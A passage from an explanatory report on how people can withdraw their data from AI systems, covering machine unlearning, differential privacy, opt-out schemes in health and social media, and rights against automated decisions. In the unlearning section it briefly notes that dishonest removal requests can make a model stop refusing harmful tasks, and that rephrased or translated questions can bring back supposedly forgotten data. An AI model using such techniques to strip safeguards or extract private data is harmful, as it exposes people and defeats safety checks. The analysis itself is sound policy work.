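Moderate gradient ascent seemed to erase almost everything, including what the model should have kept, but then nearly all of it came back. The aggressive version used a learning rate (the setting that scales each change to the weights) six times as high and permanently broke the model. Marit wants a model that has lost her chats and little else, and neither version achieved that.

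The researchers recovered the forgotten material by briefly training the model on part of it again, so some of the recovery might be new learning. A fairer comparison would give the same training to a model that had never seen the material, and Xu, Du and colleagues recommend such controls. But a tenth of the forgotten material was enough to restore performance, and the model also recovered on the kept material, which was not part of the brief training. Both results suggest that much of the information had survived.

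The practical danger for Marit is also smaller than the table suggests, because anybody who could retrain the model on her chats would already have them. She has more reason to worry about recovery by people who don't have the chats. Xu, Yue and colleagues cite earlier work in which light training on unrelated data restored forgotten knowledge, though in their own tests unrelated data restored it more slowly than the forgotten material did.

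One method came closer. It adjusts only the most influential weights, and in one run with 50 requests it cut the score on forgotten material from 78.9% to 27.8%. Training on unrelated data raised that score only to 31.5%. However, the score on material the model should have kept also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%. A company would be unlikely to accept that loss in a commercial assistant to meet 50 requests.

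Information removed from a model can be recovered without retraining it. Yoon and colleagues report that rephrasing a question, asking it in another language or mixing it with other questions often brings the information back. So a company that tested only "What did Marit Claes write about her divorce?" could miss a leak that appears when somebody asks about a bookkeeper in Ghent without naming her. Storing the weights with fewer digits, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, can also bring information back.

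Removing a person's data can expose the person who asked for it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with the old and new versions may be able to compare them and work out what the developer removed. Xu, Du and colleagues also warn that dishonest requests can damage a model or make it stop refusing harmful tasks, so the developer has to check who is asking and what the change does. These dangers apply mainly to methods that alter the weights on demand. *Unlearning in LLMs*, a survey from January 2026, concludes that most existing methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness.

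### Copies outside the weights

Altering the weights achieves little if the assistant can still look the information up. Xu, Du and colleagues describe an audit in which researchers planted made-up strings in 50 chat histories and had an assistant summarise the chats into its memory. After deleting the original chats but not the summaries, they could still recover the strings at a rate of about 20% in the worst case. Regenerating the summaries after the deletion halved the rate, and deleting or blanking out everything that contained the strings brought it to zero.

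Saved memories are the more urgent problem for Marit because they can outlast the chats they came from. They are also much easier to remove than data in the model's weights, since the company can find and delete a summary. Deleting the record of her divorce from the assistant's memory would help her more than an elaborate change to the model that left the record in place.

Removing the copies may not remove what the model has learned, however. In another experiment in the same review, researchers removed medical questions from both a model and its memory. The assistant no longer found the deleted entries, but it still answered 73% of the questions correctly. Some of those correct answers may come from ordinary medical knowledge that a retrained model would also have.

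### Filters

A filter checks what a user asks, what the model is about to answer, or both, and blocks anything about Marit. A company can install one much faster than it can retrain a model, and can remove it as easily. A filter can also block information that the assistant gets from elsewhere, such as a web search, which changing the model's weights would not do. If Marit only wants the chatbot to stop talking about her, a filter may serve her better than retraining.

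A filter that blocks the name "Marit Claes" in a model's output leaves the weights unchanged, as Yoon and colleagues point out, so her contribution to the model remains. If her bank runs its own copy of the model, that copy may not have the filter. Rephrased questions can get past the filter, and it would also stop the model from answering questions about anyone else with her name. The company has to keep her name on a list to block it.

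One related technique makes this problem worse. It adds examples of the forgotten material, with altered answers, to the instructions the model receives with each question. The company would have to keep Marit's chats for as long as it wanted the model to ignore them.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one contribution can affect a model, even before anyone asks to withdraw. Its definition uses the same inequality as unlearning but compares two training runs, one with a particular piece of data and one without it. Every outcome must be almost as likely in one run as in the other, with ε and δ setting how much the probabilities may differ. The guarantee covers every piece of data in the collection.

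Developers can limit how much a model learns from any one example by changing each step of training. They work out how far each example would move the weights, shrink any movement that exceeds a fixed size to that size, add up the movements and mix in random noise. The model still learns patterns that appear in many examples, but the noise mostly hides a detail that appears once, such as the date of one person's divorce.

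VaultGemma is the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy, according to Google Research's *VaultGemma*, but it has only 1 billion parameters. In its technical report, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) give its ε as at most 2, which means an outcome may be up to about 7.4 times as likely with a given piece of data as without it. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no memorised passages, but every earlier Gemma model they compared it with had some.

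The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, perhaps 750 words, rather than a person. If Marit's chats filled ten such sequences, the formal limit on her combined influence would be an ε of 20, and e^20 is about 485 million. Her actual influence would almost certainly be tiny, but the guarantee would no longer ensure it. A useful guarantee for users would have to cover everything one person wrote.

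Quality also falls. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma with a Gemma 3 model of the same size and with GPT-2, from 2019. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had the same models write encyclopaedia articles and used software to check each claim.

| Measure | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
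| Easy school science questions answered correctly | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Correct claims in articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Correct claims in articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

VaultGemma did no better on the science articles than GPT-2, which had not been trained on them. Ramesh and colleagues also taught made-up facts to a small model. Without noise, it learned a fact that appeared once in each pass through the data. With ε at 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in each pass, and with ε at 13 or less the model didn't learn even the facts that appeared that often. The experiment was small, with five facts at each frequency, but it shows that noise that keeps a model from learning about Marit's divorce also keeps it from learning other rarely mentioned facts, such as the capital of a little-known country.

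The drawbacks of differential privacy look more acceptable if a company uses it only for its users' chats. The company could train on other text in the usual way and add the noise when it continues training on conversations. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant loss of earlier knowledge when they did this with encyclopaedia articles, although the model learned fewer new facts. A chatbot company wants to learn from chats how people ask questions and which answers help them, but has no good reason to learn facts about Marit. Google already promotes the method for this kind of work. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a conference talk, describes how businesses can use it when they adapt a model to their own data. Using it only for chats would not protect people whose words were in the earlier text.

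Differential privacy is no substitute for removal. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that only an ε of zero would leave no influence, and a model trained that way could not learn anything. Because the looser standard of unlearning uses the same inequality as differential privacy, a company could train with differential privacy, do nothing when Marit leaves, and claim to have met that standard. The claim would be fair if ε were very small and covered all her data together, but misleading with VaultGemma's figures. Any company that says it has unlearned something should therefore publish its ε and say what it covers.

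### What to promise a person who leaves

Each option gives Marit something different:

| Option | What she gains | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | A model without her data | Older copies of the model |
| Retraining her shard | The same, at less cost if few people leave | Older copies, and usually a weaker model |
| Altering the weights | Some outputs become less likely | Possibly the information itself |
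| Filter | The service stops talking about her | Her whole influence on the weights |
| Differential privacy | Little influence from the start | That small influence |
| Exclusion from the next model | A later model without her data | The current model until the company retires it |

When a person fully withdraws a blood sample, the biobank destroys it. The owner of a small model, such as one that calculates credit scores, can do the equivalent by retraining it without the person's data. For a large language model, full withdrawal is possible only after a delay. Whether or not the law requires a company to remove data from the weights, promising to do so immediately would tempt it to use cheap methods whose results it can't guarantee.

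Excluding a person's data from the next model is the better promise. If the company trains that model from random weights, it meets the strict standard for everyone who has withdrawn since the last training run, at no extra computing cost.

The drawback is that Marit has to wait for a new model, so the developer's promise needs a deadline. Companies train new models often. The reports that Sinha and colleagues cite for the first three generations of Gemma date from March 2024, August 2024 and March 2025. A developer working at this pace could reasonably promise to replace any model trained on Marit's chats within 12 months of her withdrawal. It should also have to retire the old model by that deadline, because it could otherwise keep selling it for years. Until then, it can filter out any passage the model is known to reveal, and retire the model early if the filter fails.

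If the company builds the next model on the old weights, traces of her chats may remain, but there is some evidence that they fade. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted biographies and other text in the training data of several models, including some text that appeared during only part of the training. They found that a model can forget such text if it does not appear again. They also suggest placing sensitive text early in training and diluting it with more data. But fading is a weaker protection than excluding the chats, and the experiments with Yi-6B are a reason to test whether brief training would bring the text back.

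A deadline for removing data doesn't help once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can't change the copies other people have. Those copies can stay in use for years. For example, Ramesh and colleagues ran some of their 2026 experiments on GPT-2, seven years after its release. A developer that plans to publish a model should therefore either leave users' chats out of training or train on them with differential privacy that protects all of a person's chats together.

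## Opting out of AI training

Developers can do little about a person's data once a model has learned from it, so Marit's control depends mostly on the rule that applies before training starts. She can agree or refuse under either an opt-in rule, which makes a company wait until she says yes, or an opt-out rule. The rules differ in how they treat people who never choose, and those people are usually the majority.

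### What people do when nobody asks

Australia has tried both opt-in and opt-out rules on the same scheme. My Health Record, a national online store of medical histories, began in 2012 as an opt-in service, and by mid-2018 about a quarter of Australians had joined. The government then decided to create a record for everyone who did not refuse by 31 January 2019. About 2.5 million people refused, which the Australian Digital Health Agency put at 9.9% of those eligible. Participation rose to about 90% in a few months. Australians are unlikely to have warmed to the scheme in that time, since the news that year was full of warnings about its privacy risks.

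Most of them did nothing, as they had under the old rule. Some people don't know they have a choice, some mean to find the form but never do, and some take the default as official advice.

England's national data opt-out lets patients keep their confidential records out of research and planning. NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* reports 3,619,104 opt-outs in November 2024 and a rate of 5.40% among people registered with a general practitioner. These figures don't match, because 3.6 million is 5.4% of 67 million, which is more patients than England has. The likely reason is that an opt-out stays on file after the patient dies, while the dashboard described in NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out open data* leaves dead patients out of the rate.

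App tracking shows that many people refuse when a company has to ask. Since April 2021, Apple has made iPhone apps request permission before they track people across other companies' apps and websites. A year later, the analytics company Flurry estimated that about a quarter of users worldwide allowed it. AppsFlyer, another analytics company, counted only people who had seen the request and found that close to half allowed it.

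| Scheme | Rule | Date | Result | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Health Record | Opt-in | Mid-2018 | About 25% joined | All Australians |
| My Health Record | Opt-out | January 2019 | 9.9% refused | People eligible for a record |
| English national data opt-out | Opt-out | November 2024 | 5.4% refused | Patients registered with a GP |
| iPhone app tracking | Opt-in, with a prompt | Spring 2022 | About 25% agreed | Flurry's sample of users |

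Chatbot companies rarely publish how many users switch training off. If a service with 10 million users trained on chats by default and about 5% opted out, as in England, it could use the chats of about 9.5 million people. If it asked first and 25% agreed, which is Flurry's rate, it could use the chats of 2.5 million, though the settings page could be identical in both cases.

Not opting out is also a poor guide to what people want. The campaign group medConfidential, which defends the confidentiality of NHS records, collects the English evidence in *Opt out rates over time* (2026). In various polls, about 20% of people believed that they had opted out, so roughly one person in seven wrongly thinks so. When pollsters describe the current rules neutrally, close to half say they would opt out, up from about 40% in 2014. Answering a poll takes little effort, and many of these people would never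 fill in a form. But the gap between the 50% who say they would opt out and the 5% who have is too wide to treat a missing form as agreement.

People can opt out without being hostile to data use. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports that 64% of people who said they had opted out were confident in the NHS's protections, compared with 52% on average. They were also somewhat more likely than average to support using patient data to improve digital tools. Many of them may wrongly believe they opted out, but the finding is more consistent with wanting a say over data use than with objecting to research.

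### Which default suits which data

Medical research uses both opt-in and opt-out rules. Volunteers must say yes before they join a trial, but researchers can often reuse health records unless the patient says no. The usual reasons for the looser rule are that researchers need nearly complete records, that they can't practically ask millions of patients, and that a public body or committee checks what they do.

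Researchers and campaigners disagree about how much weight to give the need for complete records. medConfidential argues that the harm from opt-outs is always hypothetical. It points out that England's cancer registry predicted disaster and survived, and that opt-out rates are much the same in rich and poor areas. This argument is fairly persuasive for common diseases when 5% of patients opt out, but less so for rare diseases, where a few missing patients matter, or if the rate rose towards the 50% in the polls.

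None of the three reasons supports an opt-out rule for chats. OpenAI's models work without the chats of people who refuse, the company can ask every user on screen, and no outside committee reviews its training. A company could reply that people who say yes are unusual, so a model trained on their chats would serve everyone else less well, particularly speakers of smaller languages. That is a reason to ask clearly and perhaps to offer something in return.

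The opt-out rule that medicine uses for records doesn't carry over to chats. A chat service should ask each user once whether it may train on their chats, with two equally prominent buttons, and exclude anyone who doesn't answer. The rule can carry over to AI training on health records, but England's experience shows that an opt-out can work badly when people can't tell what it covers.

### Two English opt-outs

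Patients in England can opt out of sharing their health information in two ways. According to NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices*, a type 1 opt-out, often called the GP opt-out, stops information from leaving the GP practice except for the patient's own care. The national data opt-out, which replaced an older "type 2" choice, covers confidential information that other parts of the health service hold. Ministers introduced it on 25 May 2018, but according to the government's *Approval standards and guidelines*, health and care organisations had until 31 July 2022 to comply.

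The difference between the national opt-out and the GP opt-out mattered in 2021, when the government planned to collect GP records from across England for planning and research. Only the GP opt-out would have kept a patient's GP records out of the collection, but its rate rose only from 2.59% to 3.3%, while the national opt-out rate more than doubled, from 2.2% to about 5.4%. Many people who tried to refuse therefore probably used the wrong opt-out, which medConfidential blames on NHS England for clearly signposting only the national one.

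Opting out had also become harder. Before 2018, one paper form covered both opt-outs for a whole family. Afterwards, families had to give the GP a paper form for one opt-out. For the other, they had to go online separately for each person over 13 and post a different form for younger children.

Opt-outs come in bursts that follow the news. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an August 2026 letter to MPs from James Frith, the minister for health innovation. Frith reported about 20,000 extra opt-outs when the government announced a national data platform in 2023, and about 60,000 in the four months before the letter. He linked the recent rise to media interest and to mistrust of Palantir, the American company whose software runs the platform. The recent rise is only about 0.1% of England's population. Frith also wrote that the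 2021 plan had pushed the opt-out rate up from below 1%, but that can't be right, because medConfidential cites an official count of 1.6 million opt-outs in July 2018, well over 2% of patients.

### Foresight

The two opt-outs had different effects when researchers trained an AI model on NHS records. The model, Foresight, was built by University College London and King's College London. It learns from past medical events to predict what will happen to a patient next, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the researchers trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people inside a secure NHS computing environment.

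Foresight's GP records came from a collection the NHS set up in 2020 for pandemic planning and research. The online magazine DESIblitz reported that Foresight, like that collection, respected the GP opt-out but not the national one. According to medConfidential, 3.46 million people had a national opt-out in March 2025 and 2.0 million had a GP opt-out. So for at least 1.4 million people, a national opt-out covering "research and planning" did not keep them out of this research project.

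NHS England's reason was that the data were anonymised, so the model used no personal data and the GDPR did not apply. But de-identified records, with names and numbers removed or replaced, can still be personal data if somebody could work out whose they are. medConfidential cites guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, that data remain personal when identifiers are replaced. Under the same guidance, anonymising personal data is itself a use of it. So even if the finished data set had been truly anonymous, a patient could fairly have expected the NHS to leave out her records before anonymising the data.

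GPs objected too, because they are legally responsible for their patients' records. RCGP (2025), the professional body for British GPs, wanted to be sure nobody was using the data beyond its agreed scope. Pulse, a news site for GPs, reported that a joint committee of doctors asked NHS England to refer itself to the ICO and stop processing the data. NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. medConfidential (2025) complained to the ICO that the only public record of the work was a line in a 2020 register, three years before the project began.

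The project was still paused in late 2026. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the team's recent preprint contains no results, because before the pause nobody had asked for any to be checked and released. medConfidential also worries that the model contains patient data in a form nobody can inspect. The pause doesn't remove anyone's records from what the model has already learned, so it hasn't helped the 1.4 million people.

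Foresight may still help patients, and their records are much safer in a secure environment than on a company's servers. But a refusal means little if an organisation can override it by relabelling the data. For AI training, the opt-out needs to apply before anyone removes names or changes the data's legal category.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU law, will require hospitals and other holders of health data to make it available for purposes that include research, policymaking and AI training. People's data will be included by default, but every EU country must let them opt out. National health data access bodies will issue permits, and permit holders will work on the data in secure environments. Most of the provisions on reusing records apply from March 2029.

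*D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026) explains how this should work. The non-binding guideline came out of an EU-funded project in March 2026. Marit will be able to opt out, and to reverse that decision, at any time without giving a reason. The right applies whatever legal basis the user of the data relies on. This makes it simpler than the GDPR's right to object, under which an organisation can argue that its reasons outweigh hers.

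Whether an opt-out applies depends on the date of the developer's permit. Suppose Marit opts out on 10 June. A developer with a permit from 1 June can keep using her record until the permit ends, and permits can run for up to ten years. A developer whose permit is issued on 20 June can't use it. If she withdraws her opt-out on 1 September, her record can be included in any permit approved from then on, even if the office was already assessing the application. Countries may use a daily cut-off instead of updating the list continuously, but they must be able to reconstruct who had opted out on the day any permit was issued.

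Misek and colleagues defend this rule with the argument from validity that drug regulators use, and add that nobody could check an analysis whose records had been removed. This reasoning works for a study with one analysis, but less well for a developer who trains one model in the first year of a permit and a better one in the fifth, since Marit's opt-out would affect neither model. An access body could solve this by requiring AI developers to remove the data of anyone who has since opted out before each new training run, and to keep the older data only to check published results.

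The opt-out also has less obvious limits. It doesn't cover data that are already anonymous, though Misek and colleagues want countries to exclude people who have opted out before anyone anonymises or pseudonymises the records. National laws may let public bodies use the records of people who have opted out for certain public purposes if they can't get the data another way in time. Marit's Belgian opt-out won't apply to records from a hospital stay in France, and it won't stop uses outside the scheme, such as by a cancer registry that operates under national law.

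Critics of the draft feared that the rules would vary too much between countries. The MRCT Center, an American academic centre for clinical research policy, warned that if one country lets people withhold genetic data and another lets them withhold hospital records, researchers may be unable to assemble a representative data set. It also pointed out that nobody can fully withdraw data already shared with a researcher, and that AI developers often can't define their purpose precisely. The last objection matters most for AI because access bodies approve permits by purpose, and an application to build a general medical model is much harder to assess than one to train a tumour detector.

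### Objecting to Meta

For posts on Facebook and Instagram, Marit can use the GDPR's right to object. In spring 2025, Meta announced that from 27 May it would train AI on EU adults' public posts and their conversations with its assistant. It relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis instead of asking for consent, but it let people object.

On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request to stop Meta's plan to train AI on users' public data. It held that Meta had a legitimate interest in training and no less intrusive way to pursue it that would work as well. The data were already public, and users could object or make their posts private. The court examined the case only in summary, on an urgent application, so its decision does not settle the question for Europe. It counted the chance to object as one reason for allowing training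 without consent, but this is weak support when few people find the option.

*If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) describes how users can object to Meta's AI training. They open the privacy centre, choose to object, and fill in a form that asks for their reasons. Meta offers separate options for its own AI and for third parties. Two users who posted guides reported that Meta approved their objections by email. Cole, whose accounts are American, could see the options only when she made her connection appear to come from London, and she then got a message that the form was only for certain regions. The same happened with a Belgian connection. Access may depend on where the user opened the account, which could be a problem for people who have moved to Europe.

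The form asks for a reason because Article 21 lets people object "on grounds relating to" their particular situation. That wording suits someone with an unusual problem, such as a person hiding from a violent former partner, but it is a poor fit for Marit, who objects for the same reasons as everybody else. If Meta approves every request, asking for a reason only discourages people from objecting. The law can work without this requirement. For direct marketing, the same article obliges companies to stop as soon as a person objects, whatever the reason. Meta has already trained on European posts, so an objection sent today can protect only against future training.

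In October 2026 Meta also sought data through its contracts with businesses. According to Cole, the new commercial terms let Meta develop and "train" its products using content from websites that businesses connect to their accounts. After protests from artists and small firms, Meta moved the start date from 30 October to 20 November, deleted the word "train", and limited the uses to advertising and business products. The terms still allow Meta to use the content to develop those products, so deleting "train" may change less than it seems to.

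Suppose Marit advertises her bookkeeping business on Facebook and connects her website. The GDPR protects individuals, not companies, so her objection to AI training would cover details that identify her but might not cover the firm's articles on tax. People who run a business under their own name can't easily tell which information counts as personal and which belongs to the business.

### Making legitimate interest official

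The Cologne ruling left other courts free to disagree. The EU bill on which member states agreed their position in October 2026 would make that less likely. It is part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) traces to the EU's worries about its competitiveness. The European Commission proposed the package in November 2025 and expects it to save businesses up to 5 billion euros in administrative costs by 2029. The bill would let AI developers rely on legitimate interest, under an article numbered 88c in the Commission's draft.

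The EU's two data protection bodies supported the article in February 2026, provided that it came with safeguards. Member states explicitly opposed it in April, according to the Brussels news service Agence Europe (2026), but by 21 October they had accepted a version, now numbered Article 88bis.

The Commission's draft would have given people an unconditional right to object to the use of their data for AI. According to *AI* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, the member states' text refers instead to the existing rights in Article 21. If that text became law, Marit could still object, but Meta or OpenAI could answer that it had compelling grounds to continue. The company would also have a stronger case once the law had endorsed its interest.

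Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the member states also dropped the Commission's proposal to change the definition of personal data, so that data would no longer count as personal for any organisation that can't reasonably identify the people in it. The change would have made NHS England's argument about Foresight easier to make, and people whose names a company had replaced with codes might have had no right to object. The member states prefer separate rules on replacing identifiers, with technical advice from the EDPB.

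Supporters of the package want one clear rule in place of uncertainty. According to a Council of the EU (2026) paper, the Commission's stated aim is to make the EU more competitive while keeping the same standard of protection. The supporters' case has some merit, since many developers already rely on legitimate interest and European firms are less able than American ones to afford years of litigation.

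noyb replies that the text would make nearly any use of personal data lawful if it happens "in the context of AI", including old chats and the data of people who were never customers. It thinks that the references to existing rights add nothing, because those rights would apply anyway. It also expects the largest American companies to benefit most, because they hold the most data. The claim that any use would be lawful is a campaigner's reading of a short article, and courts might read it more narrowly. But noyb is right that the new text adds no safeguard of its own, and this is a bigger loss than the change of legal basis. An unconditional right to object would have been a fair price for a legal presumption in the companies' favour.

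Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position, while noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI article. Both may be right, because Germany's complaints were about the cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment. Parliament, whose position is due in February 2027, could still restore the unconditional right when it negotiates a common text with the governments.

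### Signals for websites

Developers use crawlers to collect text from the open web, which no settings page covers. Websites rely mainly on robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid. Crawlers treat a site without the file as open, so site owners have to opt out. To refuse AI training, an owner has to name each crawler that collects training data, and the number of these crawlers keeps growing.

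The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, set up a group called AI Preferences to improve on this. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group has spent nearly two years on two drafts. One defines the uses a site can accept or refuse, and the other sets out how to express that choice in robots.txt. Members have mostly agreed on what "AI training" and "search" mean, but they are still arguing about how to treat an AI system that fetches a page to answer a question without training on it.

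On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI backed a proposal written by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic that would let a site refuse AI training by all crawlers at once with a few lines in robots.txt. Many existing crawlers could read the instruction with little change, and the four companies have promised to support it by 2027. The proposal has no official status at the IETF, which lets anyone submit a draft and receives more than 1,000 a year. Cooper thinks it could still become the usual method because the companies behind it are so large.

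Cooper's main criticism is that the proposal has no setting for search. A newspaper might want search engines to list its articles but not want AI companies to train on them. Google and Microsoft, which run almost the whole web search market, could have used the group's existing definition of search to let sites express this preference. The proposal also doesn't cover pages that an assistant looks up while it answers. If Marit's old forum adopted the new signal, the four companies would not train future models on her posts, but their assistants could still find and quote them.

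Companies can ignore opt-out signals such as robots.txt, because they are only requests. Most of the largest American and European developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, promising to respect machine-readable preferences, but the code is voluntary. Changing robots.txt also doesn't affect copies that crawlers have already made, unless a developer deletes them, as the Apertus project does.

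The signal still has some use despite these weaknesses. Nobody could ask every author on the web for permission, so some kind of opt-out is the realistic choice for public pages. It should let sites refuse training, search and live lookup separately, and crawlers should have to obey it. A site-level opt-out doesn't settle whether authors should depend on site owners to refuse for them.

### An opt-out for programmers

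The Stack, a collection of computer code for training AI, lets authors opt out themselves. BigCode, an open project led by the AI company Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released it in 2022. Programmers can enter their username on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, into a tool called "Am I in The Stack" to see which of their projects are in the collection, and then ask to have them removed. Few AI developers let people check this way, and people who can't find out whether a data set includes their work have little reason to opt out.

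Hardly anyone used BigCode's opt-out process. For the second version of its data set, BigCode gathered code from about 104 million GitHub projects, announced the coming training run, and accepted removal requests until 20 November 2023. It then removed 1,561 projects belonging to 91 people and organisations, or about 15 in every million projects gathered. The proportion is somewhat higher when measured against the final data set, because BigCode also filtered out many other projects for different reasons.

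The low number probably has several causes. Some authors had published their code under licences that let others copy it, and may not have minded its use. But the second version also includes code with no licence, whose authors had never agreed to copying. Many of them have probably never heard of the tool. BigCode could find out which explanation matters more only by asking a sample of authors.

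BigCode acted on the requests before training, so people who met the deadline were completely excluded from the new models. It also requires anyone who downloads the data set to move to the newest version so that later removals reach their copies, but it has to trust them to do so.

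## Refusing a decision made by AI

Opting out of AI training would not have helped Marit with her loan, because the bank's system could still have scored her. She would have had to refuse to let the system decide, which is a form of exit even if she remained the bank's customer.

### Four rights that people confuse

Someone who asks a bank to "let a human decide" may mean any of four things.

| Right | When it applies | What Marit would get |
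|---|---|---|
| Not to be subject to a solely automated decision | Without her asking | No refusal, unless an employee has properly considered her application |
| Human review | After the decision | An employee who looks at the application again and can change the result |
| Contesting the decision | After the decision | A chance to correct errors, give her side and get an answer |
| A human route | Before the decision | An employee who decides from the start |

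A company can offer human review, a chance to contest the decision, or the choice to have a person decide instead, without offering all three. A bank employee might review Marit's file without hearing from her, and so miss that the system had counted her former husband's debts as hers. Or the bank could invite her to contest the result but have another program read her letter. Reviewing and contesting a decision are ways to correct the system's mistakes afterwards, but Marit can avoid the system only if she can choose to have a person decide instead.

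### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR works as a ban on solely automated decisions with serious effects, so people do not have to invoke it. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let people get a person to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. An organisation can use health data in these decisions only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest set out in law.

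If a bank successfully argues that automated scoring is necessary for its loan contracts, it must let Marit request a review of the decision and contest it, but it does not have to let her choose to have a person make the decision instead.

Lenders also had a way around the article, because a credit agency could argue that it only calculated a number while the bank argued that its own employee had made the decision. The EU's highest court closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide on a contract (National Law Review). The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score nearly always led to a refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

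If Marit's bank calculates its own score and an employee signs whatever it recommends, Article 22 seems to apply by the same reasoning. Marit would struggle to prove this, because only the bank knows how often its staff overrule the system. Regulators could require banks to publish that figure. In a February 2025 case about the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court also ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

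The Digital Omnibus, the package that would ease AI training, may also weaken Article 22. The Commission proposed turning it into a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Marit would then lose her best argument, that banks lent money before they had AI. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, criticised the proposal for abandoning a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' first compromise draft left the change out, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), but the change could return when governments negotiate with Parliament.

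### Britain, California and Colorado

The UK has already made a similar change. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards, and notes that the new rules do not apply to earlier decisions. According to Mondaq, the stricter rule still applies to decisions that involve special category data, such as health records. A British bank can therefore let a system decide on a loan if the bank tells applicants, hears their objections and gives them access to a person who can intervene.

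The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* proposed that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative where appropriate. It never had legal force, and the main rules now come from US states.

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), a notice from the state's privacy regulator, the CPPA. They cover decisions in areas such as lending, housing, jobs, education and health care. Businesses must let consumers opt out, but the law firm Lowenstein Sandler says they are exempt if consumers can appeal to a human reviewer. A business can therefore choose whether its customers can opt out or only appeal.

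The rules also apply only to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. They don't apply if a person who can interpret the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the power to change the decision. California's privacy statute also exempts much of the data covered by federal financial and medical privacy laws, so the opt-out will largely not apply to many banks and hospitals.

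Colorado passed a broader AI Act in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions, so it can apply when an employee merely takes a score into account, while California's rules may not. But it relies on notice, records and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

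| Place | In force | Ban on solely automated decisions | Review by a person | Human route from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Since May 2018 | Yes, with three exceptions | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | Only if the company relies on consent and the person refuses it |
| UK | Since February 2026 | Mainly for sensitive data | Yes | No general right |
| California | From January 2027 | No | Yes, if the business offers it instead of an opt-out | Yes, unless an exception applies |
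| Colorado | From January 2027 | No | Yes | No |

None of these laws gives everyone a dependable right to have a person make the decision from the start. Legislators have mostly chosen to let the AI system decide and to give people a remedy afterwards.

### Refusing an AI note-taker

Marit's clinic can meet the no-penalty standard much more easily than her bank can. Her doctor can type the notes, as doctors did until recently.

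A clinic may ask patients aloud at the start of a visit about using an AI tool to record it, put up a notice, or include the tool in its general privacy terms. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, alleging that a doctor's AI tool had recorded him without permission and that his medical notes falsely stated he had agreed.

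Even sincere consent may depend on how little the patient has been told. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) found that 81.6% of patients would agree to an AI scribe after a basic explanation. This fell to 55.3% when they learned more about the AI, the storage of their data and the companies involved. Some patients who are asked a short question at the start of an appointment, with the doctor waiting, will therefore agree when they would not have done so with fuller information.

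*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a script for diagnostic tools that would also suit AI scribes. The doctor discloses the AI in one sentence, summarizes its limits in 30 seconds, offers a longer explanation for patients who want to read more, and offers a human-only path "without penalty". All this takes 60 to 90 seconds. Marit also needs a way to change her answer later, and the natural cut-off is when the doctor signs the notes. After that, the clinic can still delete the audio, but doctors have to keep medical records, including AI-drafted notes.

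### Refusing an AI diagnosis

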